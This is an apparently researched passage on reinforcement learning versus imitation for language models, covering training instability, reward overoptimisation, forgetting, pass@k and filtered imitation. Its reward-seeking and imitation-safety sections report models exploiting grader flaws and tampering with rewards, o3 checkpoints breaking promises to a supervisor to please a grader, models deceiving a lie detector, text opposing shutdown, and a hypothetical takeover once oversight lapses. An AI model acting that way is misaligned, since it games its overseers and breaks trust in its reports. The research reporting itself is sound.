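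Matching the precision of sampling and training is a simple fix, but it can take more memory or time. A 32-bit number takes twice the memory of a 16-bit one, and giving up 8-bit sampling slows down a step that often accounts for much of a run's compute time.

### A penalty with an exploding gradient

The KL penalty can itself make a run unstable. A program can't compute the exact divergence over all possible texts, so it estimates it from samples. Let d be log ρ(y | x) − log π(y | x), the amount by which the starting model's log-probability exceeds the policy's. Two common estimates, known as k₂ and k₃, are

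k₂ = d²/2

k₃ = eᵈ − 1 − d

GRPO normally uses k₃. The two are nearly equal when d is small, but their gradients soon differ as d grows. The table shows how strongly each one pushes the text's log-probability back up.

| d | Push from k₂ | Push from k₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 147 |
| 10 | 10 | 22,025 |

GRPO usually applies the formula to single tokens, where a difference of 10 is rare. Over a text of 200 tokens, an average difference of just 0.05 per token adds up to 10. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) deals with models that don't write from left to right and can only estimate a text's probability, so the comparison has to be made over whole texts. In its tests on Sudoku, k₂ gave stable training and the highest reward, while the exponential term in k₃ is a source of instability.

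The two estimates also have different gradients when averaged over the policy's own outputs. The gradient of k₂ matches that of the reverse KL divergence, which the theory of the penalty assumes, while the gradient of k₃ matches that of the forward KL divergence, which imitation minimises. GRPO usually uses k₃, so its penalty acts like a small amount of imitation of the starting model.

Subtracting the penalty from the reward, as PPO systems usually do, avoids this bias. But *ARES* (2025) shows that in GRPO this makes the advantages noisier, because the penalty varies between outputs for reasons unrelated to the task. Leaving the penalty in the loss keeps this noise out of the comparison between outputs.

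### Does a pretrained start prevent collapse?

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that RLHF needs fewer safeguards against these failures than PPO provides. PPO's designers had in mind agents that begin with random behaviour, where large and noisy updates are a constant danger. A language model has already been through pretraining and usually imitation, so at each step it concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens from a vocabulary that may contain tens of thousands.

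Ahmadian and colleagues tested this by removing parts of PPO. They trained Llama and Pythia models on summaries and on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the results. PPO also has a setting that reduces noise but adds some bias, and performance was best with this setting off. Removing clipping and the probability ratios leaves a basic policy gradient with a learned baseline, which beat full PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate. An even simpler method, which rewards the whole output and uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline, also beat PPO, DPO and imitation of the highest-scoring samples.

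The result is good evidence that PPO was too complicated for this task. It doesn't show that a pretrained start is enough in general, because Fakoor, Tian, Deng and their colleagues also used pretrained models. Ahmadian and colleagues trained differently, with fresh outputs, fairly short answers and a KL penalty, which they describe as crucial for keeping the text coherent. The later collapses involved old outputs, mismatched precision or many turns with a search engine. Removing clipping makes little difference when it is almost never active, but it was active far more often when Tian and colleagues reused each batch 1,024 times.

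Results also depend on how strong the starting model is. Haque and colleagues found that PPO helped small models only when imitation had already made them fluent and the reward model could tell good text from bad. They suggest a perplexity below 20 as a rule of thumb for fluency, meaning the model is on average less uncertain than if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

By 2026, well-tuned runs were regular enough for developers to forecast their results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models the average reward R with the equation

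dR/dt = κη σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The reward rises quickly while the policy's outputs differ in quality and slows as they become alike. The developers fitted the constant on one run and measured the rest from the imitation-trained model before reinforcement learning began. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual ones.

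Such forecasts would be impossible if most runs collapsed at random, but a correlation does not measure how often runs fail. Verma, whose runs on software repair also collapsed, points out that published results come from the small fraction of runs that worked. The experiments with 8-bit sampling and heavy reuse are also from 2026, so large runs are now stable mainly within settings that developers have already tried.

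### Success at the wrong target

A run can also be stable and still produce a bad model. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised their summariser much harder against its reward model, the predicted quality kept rising while human judges came to like the summaries less. At the extreme, summaries of unrelated posts ended in almost the same crudely worded plea to change a policy. The reward model had never seen such texts in training and wrongly gave them high scores. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such errors because it searches for whatever scores well.

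The 30-billion-parameter model in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* went wrong in this way before its final collapse. Its average reward rose over the first four rounds, from 0.24 to 0.38, 0.50 and 0.66, but its scores on outside tests of web research collapsed after the second. The KL divergence did not reveal the problem, because each round started from the previous round's result and the final divergence was smaller every time. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The only reliable way to notice this is to test the policy regularly on something other than its reward.

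Even a tiny term in the reward can matter. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in fewer tokens. They gave correct answers a bonus for being short and, in some runs, added a length term for wrong answers. The weight on that term was between 0.01 and 0.10, while a correct answer received a reward of at least 1. Each cell below gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens.

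| Run | Before training | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length term for wrong answers, first run | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| No length term for wrong answers, second run | 88.8%, 5,553 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 59.6%, 591 |
| Weight of 0.01 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.8%, 901 |
| Weight of 0.10 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, their rewards differ only in the length term, and the division inflates these tiny differences to the same size as the difference between right and wrong. The length term's weight of 0.01 cancels out. Lee and colleagues wrongly claim in their proof that the advantages grow without limit, but their argument doesn't depend on this claim. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 3.9.

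The experiment is less conclusive. All three runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed, but so did one of the two runs without it. The paper also defines the term inconsistently. The reward formula for the experiments penalises short wrong answers most, while the analysis assumes it penalises long ones. The bonus for short correct answers, which every run in the table had, may be the larger problem. When the researchers weakened that bonus whenever accuracy dropped, the model used more than 60 per cent fewer tokens with no overall loss of accuracy.

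### Traits that spread along with the reward

Reward gaming often requires no planning, because a policy can find a loophole by chance, and the reward then reinforces its use. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models on four games with hidden flaws, including one where the model could tamper with its reward and one where it evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

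A trait can even spread when it does nothing to earn the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is depends on the covariance between the trait and the reward:

change in trait ∝ average of (trait × advantage) over the policy's outputs

Suppose a boastful tone appears in 60 per cent of correct solutions and 40 per cent of wrong ones. The tone doesn't make a solution correct, but each update reinforces boastful outputs more than it discourages them, so the policy becomes more boastful. Irrelevant details cancel out under a reward only if they are equally common in good and bad outputs, which qualifies Morris and colleagues' argument that such details cancel out. In a simulated policy trained with GRPO, the researchers kept the reward the same and varied only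 how common a trait was at the start and how closely it correlated with the quality of the policy's actions. Traits spread if they correlated with success and died out if they correlated with failure, and the equation closely matched both results.

*Beam Model Technical Report* applies the same idea to whole behaviours. If outputs with a given behaviour score g standard deviations above the alternatives, the logarithm of the behaviour's odds rises by about κη × g per batch. The model's developers could use measurements taken before reinforcement learning to predict whether a given reward would make a misbehaviour more or less common, so they could change the reward before starting the run.

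Models trained by imitation also pick up irrelevant traits, but a perfect imitator shows these, like arithmetic slips, only as often as its reference texts do. In reinforcement learning, a trait that appears in 10 per cent of outputs at first can keep spreading as long as it is correlated with success.

### Reward-seeking

Some loopholes exist in only one task. A policy could also learn a strategy that earns a high reward in every task, which is to work out what the grader (such as a reward model or a set of tests) scores highly and produce that. This is hard to detect because a model that does this behaves exactly like one that follows its developers whenever the output that scores highly is also what the developers want.

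Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what the model believed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They fine-tuned copies of the same model on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the job and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The models were checkpoints from a capabilities-only training run for OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

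| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

With more reinforcement learning, the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint had not just become more dishonest, because it was honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty and its leaders did not. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also followed the grader's supposed preferences more often on matters such as quotation marks. Their response to disagreements between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less, so it is unlikely that they were just better at absorbing the documents. The trend was much stronger in some evaluations than in others.

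Training a model to cheat has a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flawed tests. The grader's supposed preferences shifted its behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, or something particular to OpenAI's run may have produced the effect. One null result on a different model can't distinguish between these explanations.

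*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start.

A rough calculation with the log-odds equation shows why. Suppose a policy starts out using a particular trick about 400 times as often as a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Both earn the same extra reward, and each gains 0.01 in log-odds in every batch where it applies. After 1,000 batches in a single environment, both have gained 10, so the trick is still about 400 times as common. If the 1,000 batches are instead split evenly among ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gains only 1. The general strategy still gains 10 because it applies in every environment, so it ends up about 20 times as common as any one trick.

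Variety should also favour good general strategies, such as reading the instructions carefully, and developers use varied tasks for that reason. The toy model and this calculation are much simpler than a real run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. This framework should make such arguments easier to test.

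Reward-seeking may be hard to train away. The usual fix for a bad shortcut is to add examples where the shortcut fails. But a policy that correctly predicts what the new grader rewards will earn full reward on those examples too, so the update won't correct its reward-seeking.

### Whether imitation is safer

Alignment researchers disagree about whether these problems make imitation the safer method. The simplest argument for imitation is that an imitator will rarely do something that none of the people who wrote its training examples would have done. A policy trained on a reward may discover an action that no person would think of and take it because it scores well, even if it does serious harm. In the worst case, a capable policy might behave well for as long as people can correct it, then seize control of its reward once they can't.

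Defenders of reinforcement learning accept that a policy trained on human ratings will tend to produce whatever people rate highly, including outputs that mislead them. But they argue that reinforcement learning and imitation should be compared using equally useful models. An imitator that writes like an average person is fairly safe but limited. To get more from it, developers prompt it for exceptional results or train it on its highest-rated outputs, and both methods again select outputs for their effects. Imitation also reproduces goal-directed behaviour, because people pursuing goals wrote most of the reference texts. The results on filtered imitation support part of this argument, since filtered imitation has the same ideal policy as reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty. Two models that produced the same outputs with the same probabilities would behave equally safely.

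Even if a model trained with reinforcement learning and a model trained to copy its outputs behave alike, they could differ internally. Suppose developers apply a lie detector to a model's internal activity and use reinforcement learning to reward the model for appearing truthful. The model may learn to deceive the detector. A second model, trained only to copy the first one's outputs, was never rewarded for deceiving the detector, so the detector is more likely to work on it. This is a fair argument against using such a detector as a reward, but it applies less clearly to ordinary RLHF, where the reward depends only on the text.

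Early evidence for special dangers in RLHF was weak. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 became a well-known example of RLHF reducing the variety of a model's outputs, but OpenAI had trained it by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated outputs. Models trained with RLHF sometimes produced text opposing their own shutdown, but so did large pretrained models without RLHF. The o3 results are stronger evidence because they compare checkpoints from one run and show the change growing with training. They support the view that reinforcement learning can add a motive that was weak or absent before, though they come from a model without safety training.

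Imitation does not prevent a reward-seeking motive if the reference texts come from a model that already has it. A developer who trains a small model on such a model's outputs copies the results of reinforcement learning, including any broken promises the developer fails to filter out. Imitation's safety advantage is clearest when people wrote the texts, but human-written texts also limit how capable the model can become.

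## Tasks with checkable answers

The limits of human-written texts matter less in mathematics and programming, because a program can check an answer even if nobody has demonstrated it. Reinforcement learning has had its largest recent successes on such tasks. One paper reports both a success of this kind and one of imitation's clearest wins.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the models that copied it

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model of 671 billion parameters with GRPO straight after pretraining, without any reference texts. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided reward models here because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 77.9 per cent of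 the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, up from 15.6 per cent at the start. DeepSeek-V3, built from the same pretrained model in the conventional way, scored 39.2 per cent.

The model's solutions grew much longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The developers had skipped imitation because human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that led to them. But the pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model might have picked up some of this behaviour from those answers. To rule that out, the developers repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. It reached 22.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the standard instruction-tuned version.

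In DeepSeek's early attempts, reinforcement learning improved models with 32 billion parameters or more, but models with 7 and 16 billion parameters became repetitive as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores barely improved. Reinforcement learning later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, which suggests that pretraining on mathematics can partly make up for a model's small size.

R1-Zero was also a poor assistant. It mixed Chinese and English, and met the explicit requests in IFEval only 46.6 per cent of the time. So the developers started again from the pretrained model and alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. Imitating a few thousand examples raised the IFEval score to 71.7 but left AIME at 59.0, and a round of reinforcement learning then raised AIME to 74.0. After another round of each, the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 83.3 on IFEval and 79.8 on AIME. The extra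 stages added only two points in mathematics over reinforcement learning alone, but they made the model far more usable.

DeepSeek then used R1 to generate most of a set of 800,000 examples and trained smaller models to imitate them. To test whether a smaller model could do as well without imitating R1, it also trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science.

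| Test | Reinforcement learning, 32 billion parameters | Imitation of R1, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Imitation beat reinforcement learning on every test. On AIME, even a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 scored 55.5, higher than the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning.

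This result is unsurprising given the earlier estimates of bits per example. R1-Zero's whole run supplied at most about 5.3 million bits of reward, whereas 800,000 examples averaging only 1,000 tokens would give each smaller model 800 million tokens to learn from. The table leaves out what DeepSeek spent on the search that produced R1's solutions, a cost that developers who can download R1 avoid.

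### When the rules change after training

A high score on familiar problems doesn't show whether a model has learned something it can use elsewhere. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by changing the rules after training. They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read both text and images.

The first environment, GeneralPoints, is a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, such as (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 for the numbers 5, 4, 10 and 7. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. In the second environment, V-IRL, the model follows directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested with "left" and "right".

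The researchers first trained the model by imitation, then trained one copy further by imitation and another with PPO, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows the share of card hands solved or navigation steps taken correctly under the new rules.

| Task | Starting point | More imitation | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
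| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning helped and imitation hurt in all four cases. The same happened when the scenery changed. Training with PPO on routes in New York raised the model's success rate in other cities from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent, while more imitation lowered it from 16.7 to 11.1 per cent.

The paper's title is still too strong. A score of 1.3 per cent is far worse than random guessing among a handful of moves, so the imitation model was probably still answering in compass directions. All its reference texts had used them, and its training had never required it to use the rule in the prompt. More varied references might have fixed that. Even the PPO model failed about 85 per cent of the time on the card game.

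PPO's advantage also depended on the set-up. The model could try again after a program reported its errors. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, training improved the score under the new card rule by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 when they allowed ten. PPO also needed the initial imitation. Without it, the model rambled so much that the program couldn't find an answer to score, and every run failed. Too much imitation also caused problems, because PPO could not restore performance under the new rule once the model had overfitted to the old one.

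In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) used the same card game but measured performance under the new rule throughout imitation training and again after PPO.

| Model | Best point during imitation | End of imitation | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 11 billion parameters | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

Both models did best under the new rule early in imitation training, then got worse under it while still improving under the old rule. PPO restored about three-quarters of the performance Llama had lost and nearly all of what Qwen had lost, but neither model surpassed its early peak. The gains Chu and colleagues found may therefore be partly a recovery, since their starting model had also been trained by imitation.

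These differences are small. If the test had 234 hands, which fits the percentages, Qwen lost and regained only six, which could easily be chance. Llama's loss of 20 hands is more convincing. The researchers chose the early checkpoint because it did best under the new rule, but a developer who doesn't know how the rules will change can't do that. Stopping early also gives up some accuracy on the task the developer is training for.

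*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the generalization gap in models that handle images to the training data, and narrows it by filtering the imitation examples. This is plausible because GRPO in effect skips problems that the policy always solves or always fails, whereas ordinary imitation trains on every reference text. A developer may therefore be able to get part of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage by choosing reference texts more carefully.

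### Forgetting old skills

Fine-tuning on one task can damage a model's performance on others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this damage by training dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They varied the training settings, using imitation for some copies and GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty for others. They then evaluated each copy on the new task and on unrelated tests of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and programming.

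The GRPO models improved on the new task while their other scores hardly changed. The imitation models improved only by losing older skills, and the loss was worst in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. The researchers compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

The KL divergence, which measured how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the starting model's, did predict forgetting. In the language models, it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. To study this more closely, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a very small network to recognise whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The network could answer with any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Training on reference labels might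 teach the network to answer 0 for every even digit, which is correct but far from what it would otherwise do. When any correct answer earns a reward, the network can keep giving the correct answers it already favours. In this experiment, the divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

The researchers then calculated the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour and trained by imitation on them. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Imitating the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. The forgetting therefore came from the choice of reference texts, and a developer can reduce it without a policy gradient.

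A comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions supports the same conclusion. Imitating the model's own correct answers, with fresh samples throughout training, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. Learning from both correct and incorrect answers written by others caused about as much forgetting as ordinary imitation. Sampling from the current policy protected the old skills, and learning from failures made little difference. The theory of filtered imitation predicts this result.

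Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradients lead to the closest successful policy even without a KL penalty. Real runs can stray much further, as the collapses described earlier show. Verma reports that using reinforcement learning to train all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics cut its AIME score when it reasoned at length from 45.8 to 22.2 per cent, averaged over several runs of the test. A similar model trained with LoRA scored 46.7, and one trained by distillation scored 47.5. Verma blames updating every weight, but the LoRA model had trained for only half as many steps, which could also explain part of the difference. How a developer tunes the run can evidently matter as much as whether it uses reinforcement learning.

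### New abilities or better odds

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned something new. It may also have become more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

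1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first problem in 50 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 95 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

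The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, but the original model does better with 10 or more attempts because it still has a chance of solving the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

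With enough attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the original model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. Luck is even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model already assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing reasoning more reliable without adding to it. But a model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its original at every number of attempts they tried, so imitation had given it solutions it would not otherwise have found.

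Researchers were still arguing about this in late 2026. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) agrees that training without outside help mainly changes the odds of solutions the model can already produce. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable, or checkable, rewards.) *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) goes further, arguing that every gain in single-attempt success lowers success at larger k. It also cites opposing work by Liu and colleagues, who argue that the trained model stays ahead if training runs long enough.

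Some of the disagreement is about measurement. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. The limit on answer length also affects the result. For a model called DeepScaleR, the data supported a loss from reinforcement learning only when answers could run to 32,000 tokens. Shorter limits cut off more of the original model's answers, which hid its advantage. The evidence can also be thin. Verma cancelled a longer run because, in a test with 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained one solved 19.

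*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. Training made some problems solvable that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but as training continued, a growing number of other problems became unsolvable and offset the gain. Taken alone, this result is weaker than it seems, because chance could explain some of the newly solved problems. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in the next 256 attempts without any training. A second experiment avoids this weakness by restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult tests.

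Help from a stronger model makes such gains easier. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The loss at larger k is therefore avoidable, at least when a teacher can supply the missing ideas.

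The distinction between new abilities and better odds also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. If a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model will complete the proof more than a third of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now prove something that was out of reach for anyone unable to run a million attempts. The experiments by Yue and colleagues used models of at most 32 billion parameters and about 1,024 attempts on most tests, so they do not show how far this process can go.

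### Six attempts at software repair

Reinforcement learning can make a model succeed more reliably, but only if the model already succeeds sometimes. Verma describes a case where successes were too rare. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had to repair real faults in complete software projects from SWE-bench, with about 280 training problems. The model could type commands, edit files and run tests inside a sealed environment. It received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed at the end and 0 if they didn't.

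| Run | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary GRPO with no KL penalty | Collapsed within about 30 steps, to outputs of about four tokens |
| 2 | A KL penalty and a clipping rule to preserve entropy | Survived, but oscillated |
| 3 | Adjusted penalty, clipping and learning rate | Entropy stable, reward falling |
| 4 | Partial credit and a different way of averaging the loss | First stable reward, then overfitting |
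| 5 | More problems and a constant learning rate | Collapsed at steps 18 to 22 |
| 6 | Lower, declining learning rate, stronger clipping and at most ten turns | Stable for 146 steps, but learned nothing |

Several of these runs changed more than one setting, so it is hard to say which change made the last run stable, even though Verma presents them as a lesson in changing one thing at a time.

That run shows that training can be stable without making the model better at repairing faults. Its average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, and only about 5 per cent of attempts passed any test. Even if all of those attempts had been complete repairs, two-thirds of groups of eight would have contained no success. Partial credit solved the problem of missing gradients, but it rewarded actions such as running commands and changing the code. The model learned to do these things and repaired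 no more faults than before.

Verma's conclusion applies only to this combination of model, reward and data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues successfully trained a model of this size to repair software using a reward. Verma notes that other teams got better results with more varied problems and more informative rewards.

Verma proposed distillation as a solution, with a stronger model guiding each token of the smaller model's own attempts. The student no longer has to succeed before it can learn, but the teacher has to know how to do the task. Verma therefore recommended keeping problems that the teacher usually solves and the student usually doesn't. The student learns little from problems both models solve, and it copies the teacher's mistakes on problems both fail.

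Distillation remained a plan, and nobody in that project showed that it would have repaired more software. Verma tested it only on school-level word problems, where the student was already nearly as good as its teacher. The score rose by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

Imitation does not help with every kind of reference text. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 22,000 human corrections to short Python programs. The model learned to make small, tidy edits like a person's, but struggled to produce more working programs. A correction shows what the programmer changed, but not how they found the fault. R1's solutions include much of that work, which may be one reason they were so useful to smaller models.

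### When there is no better model to copy

On checkable tasks, imitation is usually the better choice for a developer with access to a model that can already solve the problems and write out its solutions. If that teacher model learned by reinforcement learning, training on its solutions may also damage the student's other skills less than training on texts from elsewhere, as it did in Shenfeld and colleagues' small experiment.

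The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to distill from. People can still write reference solutions, but only to problems they can solve. DeepSeek's developers concluded from their own results that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence might still take stronger pretrained models and more reinforcement learning.

Even when there are no demonstrations to copy, reinforcement learning works only if the policy sometimes succeeds and the checking program can recognise when it has. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek had no reliable check, so it used human annotators to create reference texts and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

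## Methods that combine the two

Several methods use only some features of reinforcement learning, such as training on the model's own outputs, and keep most of the stability of imitation.

### Filtered imitation

Filtered imitation needs prompts and a reward but no reference texts. The policy generates many outputs for each prompt, a program or reward model selects the best, and the policy is fine-tuned to imitate them. The fine-tuned policy then generates the outputs for the next round.

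Suppose a policy with a pass rate of 10 per cent writes 100 solutions to a problem, and about 10 pass. Filtered imitation gives each passing solution a weight of 1 and discards the rest. A policy gradient with a baseline of 0.1 gives each passing solution a weight of 0.9 and each failing one −0.1. On average the two updates point in the same direction, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. The methods differ after the first step, because filtered imitation usually makes many updates on the same passing solutions, while a policy gradient soon samples new ones.

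Perfect training would produce the conditioned model, whose outputs all pass, in a single round. Real training falls well short of that. If a round raises the pass rate to 25 per cent, the next 100 samples will include about 25 solutions to imitate.

Repeated filtering is especially powerful when the reward is graded. Suppose each round keeps the best of 16 outputs and the policy learns to imitate them perfectly. Each output in the second round is then as good as the best of 16 from the starting model, so the best of 16 such outputs is as good as the best of 256. After seven rounds the divergence from the starting model is 18.4, slightly more than PPO produced in Stiennon and colleagues' summariser. Those rounds take 112 samples per prompt, whereas a single round of filtering would need about 178 million to match the summariser's divergence. Progress is slower in practice because imitation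 is imperfect, and a flawed reward model misdirects training here as it does with PPO.

Filtered imitation keeps two advantages of reinforcement learning: the policy learns from its own outputs, and the developer needs only a way to judge them. It drops the value function. It also drops negative updates, which made correct answers rarer in Deng and colleagues' experiments. Because the policy still produces its own training data, its outputs can become too similar.

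### SuperHF and PPO

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) tested whether RLHF needed PPO. The policy, based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, generated 16 outputs at a time. A reward model selected the best, and the policy took one imitation step on it, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

When Mukobi and colleagues varied the training settings across a total of 100 runs, 37 per cent of the PPO runs diverged. The reward rose in 15.0 per cent of PPO runs, compared with 85.4 per cent of SuperHF runs. These percentages depend on which settings they tried. With the best settings they found for each method, PPO was about as stable as SuperHF across 20 random seeds. Finding those settings for PPO took many months and hundreds of runs. SuperHF worked well from the first implementation, although each run took about six times as long as a PPO run.

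SuperHF also earned higher rewards than PPO when both started from an instruction-tuned model. The evidence that it gave better answers is weaker. GPT-4's comparisons of eight models ranked SuperHF first overall, but its preferences were circular, and SuperHF lost to a model trained only to imitate people's preferred answers. SuperHF needed the KL penalty. Without it, the model earned its highest rewards by giving nearly the same answer to every prompt.

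Large developers used filtered imitation too. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used only this method for RLHF versions of its chat model up to the fourth, and after that also ran PPO on the resulting model.

### Filtered imitation and GRPO

Later comparisons on tasks with checkable answers have produced different estimates of how far filtered imitation falls short of reinforcement learning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics problems, sampling four answers to each of 1,024 problems per iteration. The table shows average accuracy on three tests.

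| Training | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Filtered imitation | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Filtered imitation with PPO's ratio and clipping | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

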